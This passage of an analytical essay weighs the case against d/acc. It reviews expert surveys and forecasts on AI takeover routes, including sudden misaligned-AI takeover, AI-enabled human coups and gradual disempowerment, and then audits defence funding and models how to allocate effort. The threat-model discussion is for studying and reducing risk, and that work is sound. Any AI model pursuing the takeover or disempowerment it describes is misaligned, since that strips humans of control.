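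It counts only a little, though, because five years is a short time for a slow process to finish. Saeri and colleagues also concede that experts may have found it easier to picture a catastrophe from a security failure than from a gradual social shift. The scale puts permanent authoritarian rule level with one million deaths, but they suggest it may belong with 100 million. If so, a political disaster had to be worse than a bombing to get the same rating. A $100 billion loss would be terrible, but it would not be a takeover.

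Readers also can't treat the percentages as shares of a total, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers is more a cause of other risks than a way to lose control.

The panel had its own biases. Experts could nominate themselves, which may have attracted the more worried ones, and 79% of those who reported their region lived in Europe or North America. Experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, so the ratings for each risk came from the people who think about it most.

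A separate question avoided that last problem by letting every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose centralisation of power, and 22.1% chose large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. Perhaps the severity scale, which covers deaths, dollars and rights violations, misses what worries experts about overreliance, or perhaps non-specialists overrate it.

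The last column of the table bears on another part of the charge, that d/acc prefers dangers that are easier to reduce. The experts thought practical safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by about 39% for centralisation of power, so they evidently believed the danger from concentrated power could be reduced too. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

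### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

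| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

These numbers don't measure gradual disempowerment without mass death. If people lived in comfort for centuries under institutions that ignored them, the forecast would not include this as a catastrophe. Even a slow decline into poverty that killed billions over 50 years might not count, because it might never kill a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. Some of the very deadly events that the figures do include would be sudden takeovers, but others would leave humans in charge, such as a pandemic started by a terrorist with an AI assistant.

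The panel also forecast smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the likely cause. Military systems came next, while deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents ranked lower. These answers give some support to d/acc's interest in secure and resilient systems, but they are weak evidence about takeover, because a faulty controller at a power station can kill 50 people without anybody gaining control.

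The panel question closest to political capture was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently rates two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, though, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two more become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

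Countries can become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI and can later recover, so the gap between this 25% and the 5% for a mass-death catastrophe by 2050 does not show that experts fear political capture five times as much. A useful comparison would need a forecast of regimes that AI makes permanent, which the institute did not ask for.

### What people worry about and want to fund

Some surveys asked about priorities, though they can look like evidence about how likely each route is. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. They published answers from the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

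The organisers then asked whether people working on these threats should direct more or less effort towards various dangers. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, and the rest leaned towards less.

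Attendees' priorities don't show that they think a coup by humans with AI is more likely than a takeover by AI. Someone could think an AI takeover is three times as likely and still want the next dollar to go to preventing coups, because so few people work on them. One respondent said they had mainly rated how neglected each danger was. Another wanted less effort on AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

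The headline probability of 25% has a related weakness, since respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One would not count a future in which today's humans are gone but humans' considered preferences still have a major influence. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even now. These differences complicate any attempt to derive a figure for gradual disempowerment from the 25%.

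Responding to the published results, a critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them widely read memos promoting work on AI-enabled takeover, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied. They had soon started ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and the memos about dangers from obedient AI did well. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though they lacked the full data.

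Both could be right, since attendees may have voted for those memos because they already agreed with them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought as missing from the organisers' circle, but an attendee judged that about two and a half of them were decently represented. One of these schools studies how AI systems and social institutions interact. Its members might care most about gradual disempowerment, so a shortage of them would tend to make that route look less important.

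The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, collected 362 survey responses from its members and from affiliated institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal report that only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents' main worries included lost jobs, democratic backsliding and powerful AI companies gaining control over their regulators. Brandt and Segal add in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75% expect private and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035.

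These answers fit the story of gradual capture well, since a company capturing its regulator is one of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the respondents were predicting the balance of power over about a decade. Nobody asked them whether humans would permanently lose control, which is a far more extreme outcome than AI companies having too much influence.

Answers also differed by age, with 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expecting a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, against 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Such concentrated control would make AI-enabled human takeover easier. Among those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over, so a younger sample might have looked more worried about concentrated power.

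The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another US think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals (*AI and the Future of National Security*). IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest risk they would accept in pushing for continued US leadership in AI. The figure is for AI catastrophe as a whole, not for each route.

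### Is gradual loss the default?

The best support for the claim comes from individual forecasts. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch (2024) estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first human-level AI systems and goes extinct as a result. He gives an additional 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually cede the economy to machines until pollution, depleted resources or armed conflict kills everyone, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. The gradual route therefore accounts for about 59% of his total extinction risk (50 ÷ 85).

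A commenter objected that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people could also kill them quickly, by design or by accident, so the slow process might never finish. Critch agreed that sudden loss of control is the likelier cause of any extinction complete by 2035. In his forecast, most deaths from the gradual route come between 2040 and 2050. So although he clearly rates the gradual route as likelier overall, he ranks sudden loss of control higher over the shorter period.

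Other writers call gradual loss the default without giving a number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the "baseline scenario", but only "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in the second they have to keep control of a world full of AI systems that outcompete them, and he knows of no good plan for that.

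This condition makes a large difference to the probabilities. Let *s* be the chance of a sudden takeover and *g* the chance of gradual disempowerment if no sudden takeover happens first. Leaving out other routes, the overall chance of gradual disempowerment is (1 − *s*) × *g*. It is the likelier route only if:

*g* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

If someone puts the chance of sudden takeover at 20%, gradual disempowerment is the likelier route only if *g*, its chance when people avoid a sudden takeover, is above 25%. At Critch's 35%, *g* has to be above 54%, and his own figures imply 77%. At 50%, gradual disempowerment can't be the likelier route, even if *g* is 100%. A person can therefore believe that gradual disempowerment is the default and still think sudden takeover is more likely.

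People known for worrying about AI seizing power seldom split their estimates by route either. Astral Codex Ten names Yudkowsky among those who described the classic story of a sudden, superintelligent takeover. If most of his estimate of above 95% refers to that story, it leaves little room for anything slower. In a discussion of the summit survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and called it his main reason for expecting mass deaths in that time. He didn't say how much of the 35% would be sudden.

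Kulveit and colleagues, who have done most to publicise the gradual route, do not claim that most experts agree with them. In their January 2025 paper, they wrote that discussions of AI risk largely focused on deliberate misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems. They called for different research on the gradual route but did not estimate how likely it was. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, thought that catastrophic risk really comes from slow structural harm, and that the top misconception is that it comes from rogue AI. Other respondents named quite different misconceptions.

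The claim that many forecasters rate gradual capture the most likely route is mostly unsupported. Critch does, and others might if they gave numbers, but the one survey that asked the right question found no clear favourite. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that many specialists take gradual loss and concentrated power seriously. It doesn't support d/acc's defenders either, because it doesn't show that most forecasters consider sudden takeover the most likely route.

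An estimate for gradual disempowerment could start from 36% or 59%. The 36% comes from averages in a 2020 survey that left out the version with obedient AI, and the 59% comes from one man's estimate of extinction. Someone who finds Yudkowsky convincing would use a figure close to zero.

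## How to measure what present defences cover

The other claim in the case against d/acc is that it gives gradual capture little attention. An auditor can test this by measuring coverage of each route. The auditor first has to decide whose work to include, what to count as effort and how to match projects with routes. People who decide differently can get opposite answers from the same grants, so it helps to write the decisions down before adding up the effort.

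### Whose work to include

The narrowest audit would count only Buterin's own giving. Balvi's grants all concern biology, so this audit would show no coverage of gradual disempowerment. It would also reveal little about the movement, since a donor who knows about pandemics can sensibly leave the economy to others.

A wider boundary includes everyone who uses the name "defensive acceleration", or def/acc. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, announced a small group of founders who would build defensive companies at Entrepreneur First in London that September. The name has spread to OpenAI, whose *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* uses it for a scheme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, granted $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study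 of far-UVC, a kind of germ-killing ultraviolet light. The study fits Buterin's programme closely, but a search for the name would miss it.

The widest boundary includes all spending on resilience to AI. This avoids arguments about labels, but most of the money comes from people who never endorsed d/acc, so the result describes the whole field of defence rather than Buterin's part of it.

It is also hard to tell which spending counts as defence against takeover. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised a combined $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million in grants from the foundation for scientific datasets, such as data on how the body absorbs drugs. An auditor who used the $25 billion figure would count drug research as a defence against takeover.

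A search for "AI resilience" can also leave out too much. It would find hardly any courts, election offices or competition regulators, though all of these help people keep control of institutions. Adding their budgets would raise the coverage of gradual disempowerment, just as adding every company's spending on computer security would raise the coverage of hacking.

### What to count

Measuring coverage by money can give very different results from measuring it by number of projects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. In 2026 the same funder approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution. Counting projects would give the 2025 grants over 200 times the weight of Resolution, while counting dollars would give them slightly less weight than Resolution.

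The difference matters most for work on institutions, which is often split into small projects. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. Counting projects would make that fund look far larger than almost anything in biology.

Counting the people who work on each route would also show whether anyone works on it full time. Research on how to prevent a coup needs little money beyond salaries, whereas vaccine development also needs laboratories and trials. Judged by money alone, a cheap field will look neglected even when it has all the staff it can use. A headcount would need its own survey, because grant totals don't show how many people are funded.

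An auditor who uses money as the measure still has to separate promises from payments. According to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. It then approved $1 billion in eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it. Each figure correctly measures the foundation's giving, but the largest is about 24 times the smallest.

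Gifts in kind raise a similar problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes AI tools, training and technical help, initially for operators of essential services in the United States. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will add up to £200 million to the government's £100 million, in credits and model access instead of cash. A credit may cost a company much less than its list price. Gifts of AI also suit some purposes better than others. A model can search code for flaws, but giving a trade union access to one does not give it bargaining power.

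### How to match a project with a route

One rule is to go by stated purpose, counting a project towards a route only if the funder names that danger. Two auditors who read the same documents should mostly agree, but funders describe their work in whatever terms suit them. The Pretoria study is listed under pandemic preparedness, so it would not count as a defence against AI takeover, although ultraviolet light kills a virus whether a person or an AI designed it. The same lamp would count in full if it were funded under Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, which mentions both people who misuse AI and AI systems themselves as sources of danger.

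The other rule is to ask which route the work would obstruct. This rule treats identical lamps the same way, but it requires a judgement about cause and effect for every project. Labels give only limited help with that judgement. For instance, Open Philanthropy files a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield under risks from advanced AI, although the grant is for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general.

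The auditor must apply the same rule to every field. An auditor could easily credit air filters with stopping an AI-made plague because they would work, then give no credit to a workers' rights project because its founders never mention takeover. Workers' rights would then look neglected only because the auditor had switched rules.

Many projects are relevant to more than one route. The simplest approach is to count such a project in full under each route, so the coverage figures can add up to more than 100%. Two people should also code the list of projects separately and publish a range wherever they disagree.

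### A small audit

The audit below uses the widest boundary, cash commitments announced for 2026, and the rule about which route the work would obstruct.

Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million partway through 2026. In 2025 it gave over five times as much to AI as to biosecurity, so the general complaint that funders prefer pandemics does not apply to the largest funder.

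By June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The grants cover biology, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. Zaremba does not divide the sum among these areas, so the table assumes four equal parts. A separate programme on the economy starts with $250 million (Siddarth and Zaremba, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*). Humanity AI (2026) is offering $10 million to US nonprofits for projects that give communities more power over how AI is built and governed.

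The UK laboratory stands in for government programmes, with a pound taken as $1.30. Asterisks mark cells that rest on judgement.

| Field and cash committed | Sudden takeover | Slow deliberate takeover | AI-enabled human takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building: Coefficient Giving, $1,000M | $1,000M* | $1,000M* | Some* | Some* |
| Biology: Coefficient Giving, $150M; UK laboratory, $130M | $280M* | $0 | Some* | $0 |
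| Mixed resilience: OpenAI Foundation, $130M | $98M* | $33M* | Some* | Little* |
| Economy and public control of AI: OpenAI Foundation, $250M; Humanity AI, $10M | $0* | Some* | Some* | $260M* |
| **Share of the $1,670M total** | **82%*** | **62%*** | **Unknown** | **16%*** |

The two unmarked zeros are true by definition, because neither slow route involves a pathogen. "Some" means that the work probably helps but the funder gives no figure for how much. The calculation excludes these amounts, so the shares are minimums, given the choices made here.

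Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Part of the money will pay for new work on the economics of AI, which could help people notice that they are losing influence. Better alignment would also help against this gradual loss of influence, which Paul Christiano describes as "going out with a whimper".

The figures also cover different periods. Coefficient Giving's AI figure is a forecast for the whole year, its biosecurity figure covers only part of the year, and the laboratory's money may last several years.

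The table leaves out Buterin and Balvi because Buterin's 2025 review mentions Balvi's grantees without giving sums. It also leaves out Entrepreneur First, because Clifford describes the def/acc programme as one he ran in 2024. Even if ten start-ups had each taken the full $250,000 on offer, they would have added only $2.5 million to the total, or about 0.15%.

Other reasonable decisions change the 16% a great deal:

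| Change to the audit | Coverage of gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Leave out Coefficient Giving's AI money, because d/acc is meant to work alongside alignment | 39% |
| Add OpenAI's cyber defence commitment at its face value of $1 billion | 10% |
| Add two $50 million funds for communities and city services, and count both in full | 20% |
| Give the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme no credit | Under 1% |

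One of the two $50 million funds is the grant round for 163 nonprofits. The other, from the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation, will help cities use AI to improve public services. An auditor could say that this makes city governments more capable, and so better able to act for their residents. But it moves public work from people to AI, which is part of how Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to stop needing people. The main table omits the fund partly for this reason, and partly because the economic programme also plans to strengthen public institutions, so counting both could count some of the same money twice.

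### The programme that decides the result

Nearly all the money in the gradual column comes from the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme. Whether the programme belongs there depends on the coding rule, and the Foundation's own headings don't settle the question. Zaremba puts AI's economic effects within the resilience agenda but runs the work as a separate programme. The Foundation's job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* lists the future of the economy under AI Resilience.

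The programme's stated purpose is economic security. Siddarth and Zaremba want better measurement of AI's effects, help for workers who lose their jobs, and new ways to share the gains. They never present it as a defence against takeover, so a strict coder would give it no credit as one. A more lenient coder might give it some credit for their interest in giving workers a say over how employers use AI, and citizens a voice in the institutions that shape the economy.

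The coder classifies work by the route it would obstruct, so each part of the work has to be assessed separately. Insurance against lost wages would help a family through a bad year, but it wouldn't give the family any more influence over an economy that no longer needs its labour. Measurement might give early warning, but somebody would still have to act on the warning.

The long-term plans are a better match. They include public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska, and taxes that could respond when gains become concentrated or labour's share of income falls. If households own part of what AI produces, they can keep spending even as wages fall, and firms keep a reason to serve them. The design matters a great deal, because a government has less leverage over people through property they own than through payments it can withdraw.

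The programme doesn't publish how it divides the $250 million among its three areas. If each gets a third, the long-term work gets about $83 million. The next table shows how this changes the coverage of gradual disempowerment, first in the Foundation's two programmes combined ($380 million) and then in the whole audit.

| How the auditor codes the economic programme | OpenAI Foundation only | Whole audit |
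|---|---|---|
| By stated purpose, read strictly | 0% | 0.6% |
| By route obstructed, long-term work only | 22% | 6% |
| By route obstructed, all of it | 66% | 16% |

The 6% is probably the fairest figure for the whole audit, since the case for the long-term work is much stronger than the case for the rest, but it depends on an invented split. Someone could use the top row to argue that funders ignore gradual disempowerment, or the bottom row to argue the opposite, without misreporting any grants.

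### Tools that fit more than one route

Within d/acc, the verdict depends more on tools than on money. Buterin opens his 2025 review by listing the previous year's progress: open-source vaccines, healthier indoor air, Community Notes, prediction markets, zero-knowledge proofs in government ID and social media, and open-source medical imaging. The first two are plainly biological defences, and imaging has no obvious link to any takeover route. The other three might protect institutions. Between none and half of the list therefore addresses gradual disempowerment, depending on how many of those three count as defences against it.

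A useful test of a defence is whether it would leave people with more say than they would have without it in a world where every AI obeys its owner and companies keep automating.

Community Notes passes in part, because it lets the public keep some of the power over what it believes. It would no longer do so if AI systems wrote and rated most of the notes. Even when it works well, the tool does nothing about wages or the replacement of officials by software. Its clearest use is against persuasion, whether by an AI or by a person using one.

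Prediction markets do worse on the test. A minister can learn from them that a policy will probably fail, but the minister already had the power to decide. Markets could even speed up the loss of human influence if institutions followed their prices automatically and machines placed most of the bets.

Privacy tools mainly defend against AI-enabled human takeover. A ruler who can't read people's messages will find it harder to stop a protest before it starts. Privacy tools do little against the economic part of gradual disempowerment, since encrypted messages give no influence to a clerk who has lost their job to an AI. They might do more against the political part, because people's ability to organise helps keep a government responsive.

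Deliberation software such as pol.is has the best claim to be counted, provided somebody has to act on the result. Buterin notes that it uses ideas very similar to those behind Community Notes but suits groups that are already fairly cooperative. Residents gain some power if their town must debate any proposal with broad support, but not if it only publishes the results. Two projects with the same code could therefore belong in different columns.

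Open models, which anyone can download and run, may help against one route to takeover but make another more likely. They make a coup harder because a small group can less easily keep the best AI for itself. But they also give attackers capable systems and make it cheaper to replace workers. Buterin recognises part of this problem, writing that people who promote decentralised AI without enough attention to defence may avoid a global dictatorship, but have no good answer to humans as a whole losing power to AIs. Humanity AI prioritises open models for projects built around AI, so part of its $10 million may advance the route it is meant to obstruct.

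Buterin's newest way of allocating grants is just as hard to classify. In "deep funding", human jurors compare small random samples of projects, and competing AI models fill in the rest of the comparisons. The final result comes from the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Buterin compares the AIs to an engine and the humans to a steering wheel. This could be a good way for people to keep control of more decisions than they have time to make. It could also be an early case of people handing most decisions to AI. Whether it is depends on what happens when the models are wrong about a question that no juror examined.

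For each of these tools, an auditor can record a range and the reason for it. Giving each tool half a point would produce a tidier total but hide the disagreement that the answer depends on.

### What public figures leave out

The audit has no separate sum for research on gradual disempowerment, concentrated power or AI-enabled coups, because Coefficient Giving's totals don't split these out. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving mentions the research organisation Forethought as a good place for the kind of big-picture work that Tom Davidson, co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, used to do on Coefficient Giving's staff. It says it can support such work in some cases but doesn't give an amount. A proper total would have to be collected grant by grant from the research groups, and until then the gap in the table shouldn't be read as a zero.

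Secret government programmes and AI companies' spending on protecting their own models are missing too. Both probably favour cyber defence and military risks over slow economic change, but outsiders cannot check. Published totals also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Later that year it expected the total to almost triple, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

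Finally, a low figure may mean there is little to fund. Coefficient Giving says that for many of its best grants it first had to recruit a founder or help create an organisation. It also sees a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money on the idea. It says technical AI safety used to be short of useful lines of research, but by early 2025 was short of money and talent instead. Its grants then more than tripled within a year. Research on gradual disempowerment could still be short of useful lines of research, as technical safety was until recently.

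There is some evidence on the other side. In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and social resilience from more than 400 applications, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. The winners share $1 million, or roughly $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million more (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). With so little money, OpenAI must have turned down some projects that a larger fund would have supported. But the 400 applications don't show how many people have a workable plan against gradual disempowerment, because the call covered many subjects. One winner, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will work on biological weapons.

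Funders could largely settle whether work on gradual disempowerment lacks money or people by publishing what they reject. If they turned away good proposals for lack of money, the field needs a bigger budget. If they received hardly any good proposals, it needs people who can turn the theory into projects. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its own work.

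## How to score a defence by the risk it removes

The right way to divide a budget among takeover routes depends on how likely each route is, how bad its outcome would be, how much another unit of effort would achieve, and how much effort the route already gets. A funder who divides the budget in proportion to likelihood ignores the other three factors. If a field has few projects worth funding, extra money does little good there, however likely the danger is. Similarly, someone who thinks a flood is twice as likely as a fire may still buy a smoke alarm first, because an alarm costs much less than a flood wall.

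### The formula

Let p be the probability of a route, L the loss if it succeeds, x the effort spent against it and k its tractability. The residual risk, which remains after the defences have had their effect, is:

residual risk = sum over all routes of p × L × exp(−k × x)

The last term, exp(−k × x), is the share of a route's original risk that remains after x units of effort. It equals 1 at zero effort and shrinks towards zero as effort rises. If k is 0.2, each unit removes about 18% of the remaining risk, so about three and a half units cut the risk in half. If k is 0.05, each unit removes about 5% of the remaining risk, and halving it takes about 14 units.

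The probability has to describe the world before the funder spends anything. Forecasters usually assume that other people will build some defences, which is fine as long as the funder doesn't count those defences again in x.

To find the best split, imagine moving a small amount of money from one route to another. A little extra effort on a route lowers its risk at this rate:

p × L × k × exp(−k × x)

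(This is the slope of the route's term in the first formula, with the sign reversed.) If the rate is higher for biological defence than for cyber defence, moving a dollar from cyber to biology lowers the total risk. It also brings the two rates closer together, because biology now receives more money and cyber less. Moving money stops helping once the rate is the same for every route that receives any. A route should get nothing if even its first dollar would achieve less than that common rate.

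### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder has 10 units of effort. Biological attack and cyberattack, two forms of sudden takeover, each have a probability of 0.25 and a tractability of 0.2. Gradual disempowerment has a probability of 0.5. The loss from each of the three is set at 1. The example assumes that an AI would use only one kind of attack, so no risk is counted twice, and it leaves out AI-enabled human takeover. Since the probabilities are shares of the total danger, a residual risk of 0.68 means that 68% of the danger remains.

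Suppose first that gradual disempowerment is hard to prevent, with k at 0.05. If each kind of attack gets a units and gradual disempowerment gets g, the best split satisfies:

0.25 × 0.2 × exp(−0.2a) = 0.5 × 0.05 × exp(−0.05g)

Taking logarithms gives 0.2a − 0.05g = 0.693. The budget requires that 2a + g = 10, so a is about 4 and g is about 2. Gradual disempowerment therefore gets a fifth of the effort, although it carries half the risk, and the residual risk is 0.677. Splitting the effort in proportion to likelihood would give gradual disempowerment 5 units and leave a risk of 0.693, which is worse than the 0.684 left by ignoring that route.

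The table repeats the calculation for other values of k.

| Tractability of gradual disempowerment | Best effort on it | Risk left by best split | Risk left by proportional split | Risk left by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 units | 0.677 | 0.693 | 0.684 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 units | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.684 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 units | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.684 |
| 1 | 3.0 units | 0.273 | 0.307 | 0.684 |

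With these numbers, the proportional split happens to be exactly right when k is 0.1. When k is below about 0.037, gradual disempowerment should get nothing. Its best share first rises with tractability and later falls, because a very tractable problem needs only a few units.

Ignoring gradual disempowerment when k is 0.2 is a much worse mistake than spending 5 units on it when k is 0.05. The first leaves a funder 0.199 above the best score, and the second only 0.016. So a funder who doesn't know k has some reason to spend more on gradual disempowerment than the most pessimistic estimate of k would justify.

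The dispute over tractability matters about as much as the dispute over probability. The published forecasts gave starting points of 36% and 59% for the probability of gradual disempowerment. If k is 0.05 and the two attacks split the remaining probability equally, the best share for gradual disempowerment is zero at 36% and 4.5 units at 59%. If the probability stays at 50%, raising k from 0.037 to 0.2 moves the best share from zero to 5.6 units.

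The formula also assumes that every unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and that a blocked attacker doesn't try another route. The first assumption fails for a defence that does nothing until it reaches a certain size, such as a treaty that is useless until most large countries sign. For a defence like this, a small budget can be the worst option. Suppose the first 4 units spent on gradual disempowerment achieve nothing, and after that k is 0.2. A funder who judges the defence by what the first dollar achieves will spend nothing on it and keep a risk of 0.684. One who spends 2 units wastes them and ends up at 0.725. Spending about 8.3 units is best and brings the risk down to 0.633.

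### Cyber defence

Of the three fields, cyber defence has the most detailed public record of what effort achieves. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software developers access to its Mythos model so they can find security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by the security company VulnCheck. Seven months into Glasswing, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so about 4% of reported flaws had a recorded fix. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a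 fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

Even at 12%, flaws are being found far faster than they are fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between early September and early November, the total number of findings in the ledger grew by 11,813, while the number with the status "fixed" grew by 15. Patches take time, so some of the gap will close, but maintainers would need to work many times faster to catch up.

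Scans find possible software flaws faster than people can review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. The company now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

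A single k for "cyber defence" would therefore mislead a funder. While thousands of reports wait for an answer, spending more on finding flaws may achieve almost nothing, but spending more on checking the reports and repairing the flaws could achieve a lot. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This fits the idea that careful checking makes each report more valuable, although the projects differ and KIberblick is describing its own service.

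A fix also works only where it is installed, and Anthropic points out that a released patch may not be installed widely. And most flaws never help an attacker. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The other 440 may never have been much use to attackers, or Anthropic may have found them before anyone could use them. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, favours the first explanation.

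Patching may also break the formula's assumption that each unit of effort removes less risk than the one before, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws, and an attacking AI has a 30% chance of finding each. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The table shows that this chance falls slowly at first as flaws are patched.

| Serious flaws left | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
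|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |

Fixing the first flaw lowers the attacker's chance by about one percentage point, and fixing the second-to-last lowers it by 21. On these numbers, repairing 12% of the flaws in every program would reduce the risk very little, while repairing nearly all of them in a few critical programs would reduce it a great deal. Defences that limit the damage from any single flaw, such as isolating programs from each other, partly avoid this problem because the attacker must then exploit several flaws in sequence.

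### Biological defence

Air filters and germ-killing lamps work well in a laboratory. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) note that one manufacturer's filter removed more than 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. Their trial tested such filters in ordinary use by randomly assigning English care homes either to receive them in shared rooms and bedrooms or to carry on as usual. 91 homes completed the study.

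Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter in the homes with filters and 1.04 in the others. After adjusting for differences between the homes, Hay and colleagues estimate that the filters cut the infection rate by 8%, with a 95% interval from a 36% fall to a 33% rise. The trial therefore detected no benefit, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. The bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour, which is about two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-metre room. Stronger filters might do better, if residents would put up with the noise and the draught.

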